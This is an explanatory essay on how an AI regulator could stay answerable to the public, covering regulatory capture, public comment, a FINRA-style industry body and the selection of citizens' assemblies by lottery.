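Speed is the best argument for voluntary schemes. The companies that signed the White House accord had their first deadlines three months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't fine a frontier developer until more than five years later. But the accord was quick partly because it left out difficult work such as setting minimum standards. The companies will write those themselves, and if those are weak, an auditor can truthfully report that a company passed without showing much about its safety.

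California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state gives companies so much responsibility because technical expertise is scarce and they hold much of it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach also suits a government that doesn't yet know which rules it will need, because the disclosures should help it write better ones.

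The careers of the report's contributors show how few people do this work. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports under the law, and a fourth contributor works at Transluce, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI. A state that refused to hire or consult anyone with such connections would lose much of the available talent, but it could also include people without them.

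Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a public role. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help design a virus could help someone else do it, and a developer's rivals would want to read its training methods. But the July FRONTIER bill would have let companies redact "risk-prevention mechanisms", which an outsider would most need to see to judge whether a model is safe enough. Governments could show such details to some members of the public without publishing them. In American trade secret trials, jurors with no technical training examine evidence that the judge keeps from the wider public.

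## Can elections, public comment or reserved seats keep a regulator answerable to the public?

Few of the bodies that oversee AI give ordinary people a seat, so the public must rely on elections, public comment and groups that claim to speak for it. All three are supposed to guard against regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that capture is the norm, with industries usually getting the regulation they want and benefiting most from it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main US routes since 1938.

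Stigler's explanation was that the gains from a rule often go to a few while its costs are spread across many. Suppose a licensing rule keeps new competitors out of AI and earns five companies an extra $100 million a year each. If that $500 million comes from higher prices spread evenly across 340 million Americans, each person loses about $1.47 a year. Each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, but opposing it isn't worth an afternoon of any customer's time.

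That makes capture likely, but it also makes capture easy to allege, since almost any decision a company likes can look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Capture* (2014). The accuser must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The reporting on the stalled White House order for an AI regulator doesn't meet this test, because it is debatable whether an industry-run body would have served the public.

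Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good. Abolishing regulation makes sense only for strong capture.

### Influence without bribes

Bribery is the simplest form of improper influence. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in a Denver office that handled oil royalties had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. Ethics rules already forbid such gifts, and an agency can dismiss employees who accept them.

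Dependence is harder to remove because it is usually legal and often well meant. The Commerce Department can test frontier models before release only if developers hand them over. An agency may also need to hire from the companies it oversees. Its officials can come to share the industry's outlook even if they want nothing from it. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture, in which regulators tend to side with people they resemble, admire or often meet. A model tester who spent five years at an AI company may think a certain risk is tolerable mainly because their friends do.

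Whether a regulator stays answerable to the public also depends on who else is watching it. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, quotes James Q. Wilson's warning that an agency facing one organised group every day will "have to struggle mightily" to resist it. Wilson saw a different problem for agencies created in response to public anger, because the movement behind them may lose interest and leave them to face a hostile industry alone. That could easily happen to an AI regulator created after the 2026 backlash over data centres.

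### From the voter to the agency

Americans elect a president and Congress. Congress passes a law that gives an agency its powers, the president usually nominates the agency's head for the Senate to confirm, and the agency's staff write the detailed rules. In 2015 federal agencies issued 3,410 rules, about 30 for every law Congress passed, according to Yackee's research review, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019).

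Voters' influence weakens when Congress writes a vague law. Yackee cites a study by William West and Connor Raso, which found that Congress had specifically ordered fewer than half of the rules studied. Agencies wrote the others under broad permissions, usually at the urging of outsiders such as businesses and trade associations. Some agencies rely on laws that are decades old, passed by a Congress with quite different views. That would be a serious problem for AI, where a law could be out of date before the agency is fully staffed.

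Clear laws help keep regulators answerable to the public. Yackee studied 40 rules and almost 1,500 comments and found that agencies conceded less to interest groups when Congress had stated plainly what it wanted. Agencies are also more likely to finish a rule if the law sets a deadline. July's FRONTIER bill was vague on its most important point, since its only test was whether a developer's plan would "adequately" reduce catastrophic risk.

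The president has more direct control. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. In the data Yackee reports, the office suggested changes to about three-quarters of draft rules. Where interest groups had lobbied it, the text of final rules changed by an average of 18% during its last review. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were long exempt, but in February 2025 Trump ordered them to submit to review. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the president can also dismiss these agencies' leaders at will since the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter.

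These changes make it easier for voters to know whom to blame. But they also make accountability depend on one person, the president, whom voters can punish at most once because a president cannot run for a third term.

### Who comments, and whose comments change the rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to take public comments on most draft rules. An agency has to consider the comments but doesn't have to agree with them. Since the 1970s, courts have been willing to overturn rules when an agency ignored a serious objection. This gives officials a reason to read comments carefully, especially those from commenters who can afford to sue.

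In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, but other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

Later work found that comments also influence rules at earlier stages. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues studied 36 Department of Transportation rules and nearly 500 comments sent before the department published a full draft. These commenters helped shape the drafts and sometimes blocked rules they didn't want. Private conversations with officials are common at this stage, when most of the public doesn't know a rule is coming.

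These studies mostly compare what people asked for with what they got, so they can't rule out that officials would have made the same changes anyway. A company may get the change it wants because it has noticed a real mistake. In the transportation study, business influenced some rules but didn't dominate. Yackee thinks comments from state and local governments may have helped by giving officials a second source of information. That result would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

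Mass campaigns do little to balance business influence. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 letter-writing campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments more closely. Judge-Lord, who treated each campaign as part of a wider lobbying effort, also found little evidence that mobilising the public directly helped a coalition get what it wanted. Mobilisation did help coalitions recruit members of Congress, but legislators disproportionately backed coalitions led by business. These findings may understate the effect of campaigns, because groups may turn to the public mainly when they expect to lose.

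A public comment campaign may do better by recruiting varied organisations than by recruiting large numbers of people. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar in which agencies responded more to comments from diverse coalitions. A joint objection to an AI rule from a hospital chain, a nurses' union and a disability charity might therefore have more effect than 100,000 identical emails.

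The number of public comments is also easy to fake. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the federal plan to repeal net neutrality (rules against favouring some internet traffic) were fraudulent. Language models make fake comments easier to produce and harder to spot.

Research on Congress offers more evidence that the public can influence policy. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit advocacy groups with significant changes, even though business groups far outnumber them. According to a Cato Institute review of Frank Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change*, lobbying resources had little relation to policy outcomes. Both findings are evidence against the idea that money simply buys policy. But histories of major changes are likely to miss proposals that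 an industry stopped early, and the Yackee studies suggest that lobbyists are especially good at blocking proposals at that stage.

Public comment has a deeper limitation as a way to represent people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once said that it could note how many people were for or against a proposal, but had to decide on the facts and the law. That approach is sensible for settling whether a safety test works, but much less suited to deciding how much risk people should bear. In a study of workplace rules in California, Christopher Jewell and Lisa Bero found that officials paid more attention to technical arguments than to the moral and personal ones citizens tended to offer.

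### Giving a public-interest group a formal role

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger role for outsiders, which they called tripartism because a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, have a seat at their negotiations, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator won't.

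Ayres and Braithwaite were trying to solve a problem with cooperation between regulators and companies. Regulation works better when a company fixes problems promptly and the regulator, in return, doesn't punish every slip. But this cooperation also makes capture easier, since the regulator may go on forgiving a company that has stopped fixing anything. A third party with full information can notice this and sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives the regulator less to gain from looking away and the company less to gain from winning it over.

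The company could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival group could compete for it if the first became too close to the company. But competition might lead groups to oppose even reasonable settlements just to look tough. Competition also doesn't make the group representative. Consumers don't elect the board of a consumer organisation, and a group that defends privacy may have no view on whether AI should replace lorry drivers.

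Secrecy would also limit the group's role at an AI regulator. The group could appoint a few people with security clearances to see classified test results, but they couldn't tell its members what they learned.

### FINRA as model and warning

FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, reserves board seats for people outside the industry. Thomas reports that its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. However, the board itself appoints the public governors, so neither investors nor elected officials choose them.

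FINRA has power over the firms that fund it. According to a Cato Institute essay, expelling a firm can effectively put it out of the securities business. The SEC can change or delete FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

A Nasdaq case shows why outside seats and a government supervisor both matter. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found, using public prices, that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police them. Only after the SEC censured it in 1996 did it agree to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry and spend $100 million on better enforcement.

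FINRA still has many critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports a former FINRA enforcement chief's view that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms and relied on public information, so its count isn't neutral or complete, but zero is still surprisingly low. The SEC, a government agency, has also failed, missing Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated tips.

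A majority of public seats may also protect less than it appears to. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members pick up new conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. A former official might join FINRA's board as a public governor, for example, and later take a post at an investment fund that depends on the firms FINRA oversees. Nobody has measured how often such conflicts change a decision, but a rule that checks members only when they join would miss conflicts that arise later.

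Thomas wants a similar board for AI, with two or three more independent members than industry members. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of each group. If the board had FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry members could block any candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas thinks this process would select people whom companies respect. It might, but a consumer advocate known for suing AI companies would have little chance of winning a seat.

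Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its members, which would protect them from a president who wanted to punish a company or help a friend, but also from voters. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same paper that called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The newer article still concludes that one may suit AI, because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow.

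### Who should pay for the standards?

Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage-backed bonds chose a rating agency and paid it to judge how safe the bonds were. An agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing the bank to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006.

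The comparison with rating agencies fits some AI schemes much better than others. The six companies in the White House accord each choose their own auditor, which is close to how banks chose a rating agency. A brokerage can't replace FINRA with a gentler regulator, so paying compulsory fees gives it limited leverage. Thomas would weaken the link between payment and influence further by charging compute providers, who could pass the cost on to all their customers.

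Nguyen and colleagues would split the work between separate institutions. AI companies could not fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested", but they would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. For example, RAND could handle national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could examine civil and political rights. Public-interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats, and assessments of privacy and other rights would have protected funding.

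If the work is split, a company threatening to withdraw its money could damage the testing tools but not rewrite the standards. Neutral money is hard to find. Taxpayers could provide it, if Congress agreed every year. Foundations could too, but some of the largest funders of AI safety research owe their fortunes to technology companies. Even the Center for Democracy & Technology has accepted donations from large technology companies, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule might exclude one of the plan's own examples.

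Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would accept self-regulation only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", a line that the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) highlights. In *Fear Itself* (2026), the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins, argues that workers and civil society should also have a say.

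Nguyen and colleagues don't trust industry to write its own standards, and Steele doesn't rule out an industry body, so the two plans differ mainly on what has to come first. Nguyen and colleagues think a well-designed body could start with voluntary participation and earn trust. Steele's argument implies that a government regulator should already be in place, because creating an industry body first may be the reason Congress never creates a government one. The history of FINRA's predecessor supports Steele on this point, since the SEC was there to step in. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such supervisor.

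### Is an ordinary agency representative enough?

Defenders of ordinary agencies can argue that democracies already regulate dangerous technologies through them, and that hardly anyone demands a citizens' vote on aircraft engines. An agency must publish its drafts, answer objections and give reasons that a judge can check. If it fails, voters know which president appointed its head, whereas they would have no single person to blame if a board shared among companies, charities and foreign governments failed.

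Experts can also resist an industry without voters watching them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite months of pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. Doctors then found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the agency's strength came from its reputation for protecting patients, which gave its staff a reason to be careful that didn't depend on elections. An AI agency could try to build the same reputation, although it would start without one.

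A common objection is that government can't match the industry's skill. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier AI's risks. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages as an industry body, including higher pay, funding from industry fees and faster procedures, but says it never has.

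A regulator could hire some engineers without paying them $1 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already sets pay outside the normal civil service scale and gets its budget from fees on those banks. It doesn't pay anyone $1 million, but some engineers would accept less to work on public safety, as many at nonprofit evaluators do.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that any existing legal or democratic institution can hold AI to account, because autonomous systems are not legal persons and punishment doesn't deter them. But the companies that run those systems are legal persons and respond to orders. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after negotiations. Veitch's argument would be much stronger if no identifiable company ran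 the system.

The better reply to the defenders of ordinary agencies is that elections don't give voters a separate say on AI. In the example below, candidate A wants to license frontier models and candidate B doesn't. They also disagree about taxes and healthcare. Five voters care equally about all three, and each votes for the candidate they agree with on more issues.

| | AI licensing | Taxes | Healthcare | Vote |
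|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | B | B |
| Voter 2 | B | A | B | B |
| Voter 3 | B | B | A | B |
| Voter 4 | A | A | A | A |
| Voter 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Result | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |

A candidate can lose an election even if a majority of voters agrees with them on each issue, including AI. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Even without the paradox, politicians can safely ignore voters on AI, because most voters care far more about prices or healthcare than about AI licences. Gallup's respondents overwhelmingly favoured AI safety rules, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

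One way to separate the issues is to elect the regulator. In some US states voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, and in others politicians appoint them. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that states with elected commissioners had lower residential electricity prices. They argued that when regulators are appointed, voters judge regulation together with everything else they think about a governor, whereas an election for the regulator is about regulation. In November 2025, Georgia voters angry about power bills removed two members of the state's utility commission, in a campaign that also dealt with data centres' demand for electricity.

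Low electricity prices are popular but may discourage investment in the grid, and an elected AI regulator could similarly favour visible benefits over preventing rare disasters. The Constitution requires the president, the courts or department heads to appoint federal officers, so only states could elect an AI regulator without an amendment. Candidates would also need campaign money, and the AI-funded networks that spent heavily on Alex Bores's House primary would have far more reason to spend on the election of a regulator who licenses their donors' models.

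## How are citizens' assemblies chosen, and how well do they match the public?

Choosing an AI regulator's members by lottery would avoid the campaign money that elections attract, because nobody would have to run for a seat. In principle, it would also give every resident the same chance of serving. But most people invited to an assembly decline or never reply, and those who accept differ from those who don't. Organisers therefore can't just draw 100 names from the population, and they spend much of the selection process correcting for that difference.

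### From invitation to seat

The usual method is a two-stage lottery.

1. Organisers draw thousands of names or addresses at random, for example from an electoral roll or a postal database, and invite those people to take part.
2. People willing to serve fill in a short form about their age, sex, education and so on. They make up the pool.
3. Organisers set quotas, which are the minimum and maximum number of seats for each category. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.
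4. A second lottery picks a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered 282 publicly commissioned deliberations from 1986 to 2019. Of these, 59% used a two-stage lottery and 22% used a single stage, in which a polling company typically recruits a balanced sample directly. Organisers of two-stage lotteries sent at least about 2,000 invitations in small places and up to about 30,000 for a national assembly.

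The lists used to send invitations leave some people out. Electoral rolls omit most foreign residents and anyone who hasn't registered, and postal lists omit people without a fixed address. Quotas can't correct for this, because these people never receive a letter. In Germany, population registers are local, so each extra town means more work. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes how the country's assembly on nutrition had to spread 20,000 letters over at most 80 municipalities, so organisers had to draw towns by lottery before drawing people.

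Typically only 2% to 5% of people invited to join a citizens' assembly volunteer, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say the rate depends on how much time organisers ask for, how much people care about the issue, and who signs the invitation. For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 (2.5%) offered to serve, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, part of a Swiss technical university, suspects that the subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it.

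### A balanced panel or equal chances

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people to fill 100 seats, and 400 volunteer. Half the population belongs to group A (people with degrees, for instance) and half to group B (people without them). But 320 of the volunteers come from A and only 80 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteered | 320 | 80 |
| Seats expected from a plain lottery | 80 | 20 |
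| Seats under equal quotas | 50 | 50 |
| A volunteer's chance under equal quotas | 15.6% | 62.5% |

A plain lottery would give all 400 volunteers a 25% chance of serving, but the panel would resemble the volunteers rather than the public. Equal quotas for A and B would make the panel match the public, but a volunteer from B would then be four times as likely to serve as one from A. No method can both give volunteers equal chances and match the public while the volunteer pool itself is unrepresentative.

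Quotas look less unfair when chances are measured from the invitation. Groups A and B each fill 50 seats from 5,000 invitations, so the average person invited from either group has a 1% chance of serving. The higher odds for B's volunteers offset the group's lower response rate. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) extends this reasoning to individuals. Its method estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and gives better odds to those who were less likely to, so that chances are nearly equal across the population. However, the estimates have to come from survey data, and someone who would never volunteer still has no chance of serving.

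Organisers can also send more letters to the group that responds less often. If they sent 8,000 to B and 2,000 to A, and response rates stayed the same, each group would supply 128 volunteers and everyone in the pool would have a 39% chance of being selected. They can't target letters by education, but they can send extra ones to poorer neighbourhoods, as the organisers of Climate Assembly UK did in 2019.

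### The algorithm behind the final draw

When an assembly has quotas on only one trait, the fairest lottery clearly gives everyone within a group the same chance of being chosen. But real assemblies have quotas on four to eight traits at once, and every volunteer counts towards several of those quotas.

For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, one of them a graduate and the other not. Eight people volunteer: three women with degrees, one woman without, one man with a degree and three men without. Nine of the possible valid panels pair a graduate woman with a non-graduate man, and one pairs the non-graduate woman with the graduate man.

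| Volunteers | All ten valid panels equally likely | Most equal chances possible |
|---|---|---|
| Three graduate women | 30% each | 25% each |
| One non-graduate woman | 10% | 25% |
| One graduate man | 10% | 25% |
| Three non-graduate men | 30% each | 25% each |

Both lotteries satisfy the quotas every time. The second is fairer to individuals because it picks the rare pair a quarter of the time instead of a tenth.

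LEXIMIN, an algorithm that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues published in Nature, finds the most equal lottery for pools of hundreds of people. It raises the lowest chance any person has of being selected as far as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. Listing every panel that meets the quotas would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery among them, and adds the panel that would improve fairness most. It repeats this until no addition would help. On a 2017 laptop, it took between one second and 67 minutes.

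Researchers tested the LEXIMIN selection algorithm on the pools of ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. They compared it with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, had been using. The older method filled seats one at a time and tried only to avoid breaking a quota. In nine of the ten pools, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance under the old method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across all ten pools, the unluckiest volunteer's chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the chance in an equal lottery, with a median of 49%.

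The people the old method shut out tended to have many of the traits over-represented in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues show that they could not have made up for this by volunteering more often. The median gap between the average chance of selection and the lowest was more than a hundredfold. Since an average person volunteers 2% to 5% of the time, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to do so. One of the paper's authors works for the Sortition Foundation, which had already used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

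*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) criticises LEXIMIN for drawing from few panels. In the small example, an organiser could give everyone a 25% chance using just four panels, each pairing two particular people, so one graduate woman would always serve with the same man. The paper's alternative makes every valid panel equally likely, like the middle column of the table, but individual chances are less equal. It worked on 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries and tended to produce panels with more varied combinations of traits. The result is also harder to predict, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. That would matter for an assembly with power over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

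Volunteers can also improve their chance of selection by lying about their traits. In the 10,000-person example, someone from group A who claimed to belong to B would increase their chance from 15.6% to about 62%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who guesses the right traits to claim can raise it to 100%. Organisers can easily check a person's age or address, but few ask for proof of a degree.

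A lottery works as a public safeguard only if the public trusts it, and people can't easily watch an optimisation program choose a panel. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits live, and each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the panels they were on.

### How closely 100 people can match the public

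Imagine that everyone accepts the invitation, so that organisers can draw a panel straight from the population. Chance alone would still cause errors. If a group makes up 2% of the public, each seat has a 98% chance of going to someone else. The probability that a panel of 100 has nobody from the group is therefore

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If half the public holds an opinion, the share of a random 100-person panel that holds it has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. In about 95% of such panels, the share will be within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, of the true figure.

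| Panel size | Chance that a 2% group is absent | Margin on an opinion held by half the public |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | ±15 points |
| 100 | 13% | ±10 points |
| 150 | 5% | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | ±3 points |

Errors of this size can reverse a vote. If 45% of the public wanted to ban a type of AI model, supporters of the ban would still hold a majority on about 13% of random panels of 100. This is one reason to require a large majority for an assembly's recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė mention a rule of thumb that about 80% of members should be able to live with each recommendation. Members also hear evidence and may change their minds, so an assembly isn't meant to be a poll. Organisers who only wanted to know what the public thinks now could survey 1,000 people for much less money.

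Quotas prevent chance from skewing a panel on the traits they cover. An organiser who worries that a panel will have no disabled members can require some. But quotas usually apply to each trait separately, so a panel with the right numbers of women and people over 60 might have hardly any women over 60. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that requiring every combination soon becomes impossible. Six traits with four categories each need 24 separate quotas but have 4,096 combinations, far more than any assembly has seats.

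### What quotas miss

A larger panel reduces sampling error but not the error from self-selection. Suppose 30% of the public is very worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They will make up about 46% of the volunteer pool, since (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46. If worry is equally common among men and women, young and old, graduates and non-graduates, then neither setting quotas on sex, age and education nor sending a million letters instead of 10,000 will change that share.

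Organisers rarely know how large this error is because they have no information about most of the people who turn them down. The Swiss assembly is a partial exception, since its questionnaire also went to people who didn't want to serve.

| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Served (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in Vaud, where the assembly met | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
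| Places self on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Based on these figures, about 12.5% of those who replied but didn't volunteer were on the right, nearly twice the share among volunteers. The final draw overcorrected for education and narrowed the political gap to about one person. Members were also regular voters. But nobody knows how the 734 people who replied differ from the more than 6,000 who didn't. The organisers had asked all 734 what they thought of AI but balanced the panel only on age, sex, education, canton and politics, so it could have leaned either way on AI.

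For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), the political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed people who had turned down places on Belgian mini-publics. Some had other commitments or were focused on their private lives. Others disliked public meetings, felt unable to contribute, distrusted politics altogether or expected the panel to change nothing. If those reasons are common, assemblies will tend to lack people who have little confidence in their ability to contribute or little trust in government. An assembly on AI would presumably lose even more of the people who lack that confidence.

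*Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?* (2010), by Michael Neblo and colleagues, found that the Americans most interested in deliberating were often those least likely to take part in ordinary party politics. In Ireland, people who support and join assemblies tend to be either unhappy with government policy or unusually engaged in politics, according to research cited in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*. The two kinds of volunteer might partly balance each other, but both probably want change more than the average person does. The same paper objects that the Irish and French assemblies did not record members' attitudes at the outset, so nobody can check whether this was true of them. Although the paper reports on a competing format, deliberative polls, which do use surveys and control groups, its objection is fair.

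Demographic and political quotas don't necessarily make a panel representative in its attitudes, even when those traits are linked to the attitudes. Young people and left-wing voters, for example, tend to worry more about the climate. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and used LEXIMIN to draw panels from it, some with demographic quotas and some with party quotas as well. Neither kind of panel matched the pool's level of climate concern any better than a plain random draw did. Panels with an explicit quota on climate concern matched it much better. Attitudes to AI don't divide neatly between parties, so party quotas would probably do even less to make an AI assembly match the public's views.

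### Pay, childcare, attitude quotas and compulsion

Money and practical help can remove some reasons for refusing to take part. Of the 172 deliberations for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 44% paid members, another 13% covered travel or other expenses, and 43% gave nothing. France's climate convention of 2019–20, one of the more generous, paid a daily allowance, made up some lost earnings, and refunded childcare at up to €18 an hour. Earlier research suggests that payment attracts more young people and people on low incomes, but the OECD couldn't confirm this because its data didn't include response rates by group. Payment also doesn't address other reasons for refusing, such as feeling unqualified or expecting the government to ignore the result.

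Support has to continue after the first meeting, because even a carefully selected assembly can stop matching the public if members leave. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, dropout was higher among young, Indigenous and minority members, those with the least education and those in less secure housing. The paper proposes a better way to choose substitutes in advance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead proposes choosing a first panel that would stay balanced after the likely dropouts.

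Attitude quotas address the risk that people who volunteer for an assembly have different views on its subject from the wider public. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and selected a panel whose levels of concern matched the public's, whereas the French convention used only demographic quotas. A recent panel near Manchester on reducing energy demand had quotas for both climate concern and political views, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026). When seven members had to be replaced partway through, the organisers used market-research recruiters to find people who filled the gaps.

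Matching jurors to the public on one attitude doesn't make up for recruiting them from an unrepresentative pool. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes a British citizens' jury whose organisers matched jurors to a national poll on sharing health data. But they had recruited the applicants through a job website, a community website and word of mouth. The jurors may have held typical views on data sharing and still have differed from the public in many other ways. For example, those who came through the job website were looking at job adverts.

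Organisers of an assembly on AI would have to decide which attitude to balance. Pew asked Americans both whether AI would be good for the country and whether regulation would go far enough, and a panel that matched the public on the first question could differ widely from it on the second. The choice gives organisers real influence, and volunteers can lie about an opinion with less risk of being caught than if they lie about their age. Public opinion may also shift between the poll and the first meeting. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė add that when organisers correct for opinions, people may suspect them of arranging the result. That risk seems worth taking for AI, provided the organisers publish the question and the target before they open the pool of volunteers. If the panel weren't balanced by attitude, critics could dismiss almost any outcome by saying that only enthusiasts or only alarmists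 had turned up.

Compulsory service would do the most to reduce self-selection. Courts in many countries already require people to serve on juries. If everyone invited had to attend, a panel in the 10,000-person example would have about 50 members from each group without quotas, with only sampling error remaining. But the average citizens' assembly in the OECD's data met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, much longer than most jurors serve. Parents, carers and the self-employed would need exemptions, and each exemption would bring back some self-selection. Compulsory attendance also wouldn't make people speak. Compulsion is easier to justify for a citizens' jury, which lasts about four days on average.

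### Recruiting a panel for the whole world

Landemore and colleagues proposed a global assembly for AI because frontier models affect people everywhere. Organisers have no global list of residents to draw from, and they can't send the same letter to a billionaire's flat in New York and a village in Chad. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis tried another approach to selection in 2021.

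To choose the Global Assembly's members, a computer first drew 100 points on the map, using NASA population data to give crowded areas better odds. Organisers then found a community group near each point to act as a host. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, each host was to look for four to six candidates, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, so that nobody needed a phone or a formal address to take part. A second lottery chose 100 members from 675 candidates, with quotas for sex, age, education, region and views on climate change.

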